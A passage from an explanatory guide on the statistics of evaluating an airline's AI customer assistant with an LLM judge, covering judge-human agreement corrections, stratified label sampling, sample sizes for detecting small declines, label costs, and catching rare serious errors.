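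*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The airline's 0.31 falls in between. Arawjo's software doesn't report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels. His simulations show that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk is greatest when the judge agrees with people almost perfectly, so the correction is still needed when agreement is high.

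### Choosing which answers to label

The airline can also use the judge to choose its sample. It separates the answers that the judge failed from those it passed, labels some of each, and weights the results by each group's share of traffic. In the example, people fail 58.3% of the answers that the judge failed and 4.5% of those it passed:

0.12 × 58.3% + 0.88 × 4.5% = 11%

The way the airline divides its 300 labels affects the precision.

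| Division of labels | Answers the judge failed | Answers the judge passed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 36 | 264 | 1.5 points |
| Best division | 73 | 227 | 1.4 points |
| Mostly answers the judge failed | 250 | 50 | 2.6 points |

Proportional sampling gives the same precision as the best-weighted correction because both use the same information from the judge, so combining them adds little. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) divided real data into ten groups by judge score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Adding the correction then reduced the average squared error by only about 1% to 5%.

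Targeted sampling helps when the operator takes more labels from groups where human verdicts vary most. In the airline example, people split almost evenly on the answers that the judge failed, so extra labels there are useful. But the airline still needs many labels from the answers that the judge passed, because those make up 88% of traffic and a small error in their failure rate has a large effect on the total. Liu and colleagues found that targeting can backfire when a judge's confident scores hide disagreement with people, and they recommend starting with proportional sampling.

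Kim calculates that sampling topics at different rates can save up to 12.9% of labels when the judge predicts human verdicts well on one topic (ρ² of 0.8) and poorly on another (0.1). With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is only about 2%. That is little gain for a more complicated procedure, unless the airline also wants a separate failure rate for refunds.

### Small changes

Detecting a small decline takes far more labels than most weekly reviews provide. Suppose the airline wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88% correct, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of labelled answers it needs in each period is:

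(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take only about 200 labels in each period. With 300 labels in each period, the estimate for an unchanged assistant would still fall by two points or more about one time in five.

A fixed benchmark is more efficient for comparing two versions of an assistant, because both answer the same questions and only the results that change matter. If 4% of answers go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, about 1,200 questions are enough to detect the difference. If software can grade the answers, the comparison needs no new human labels, but the result applies only to the questions in the benchmark.

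At $8 per label, 3,800 labels cost about $30,000. With 20,000 conversations a day, a two-point fall means 400 more wrong answers a day. If each costs the airline $10 in compensation and staff time, the airline recovers the cost of the labels if they help it fix the problem eight days sooner. The airline also loses money if it goes back to an older version because of a chance drop, since it gives up whatever the new version had improved.

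### Rare failures

Suppose the assistant makes a serious error once in 10,000 answers, such as sending one customer's refund to another. If the airline draws 1,000 benchmark questions at random from its traffic, the chance that the error appears at least once is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

A sample needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of including the error at least once. At $8 per answer, experts would charge $240,000 to label them. If the experts labeled 300 answers a week, they would see the error about once every 33 weeks, while customers would encounter it about twice a day.

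If a judge reads 30,000 answers, which is less than two days' traffic, and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, people have to check about 300 false alarms to find about three real errors. A simple rule that compares the refund's recipient with the original payer would catch this failure more cheaply and reliably.
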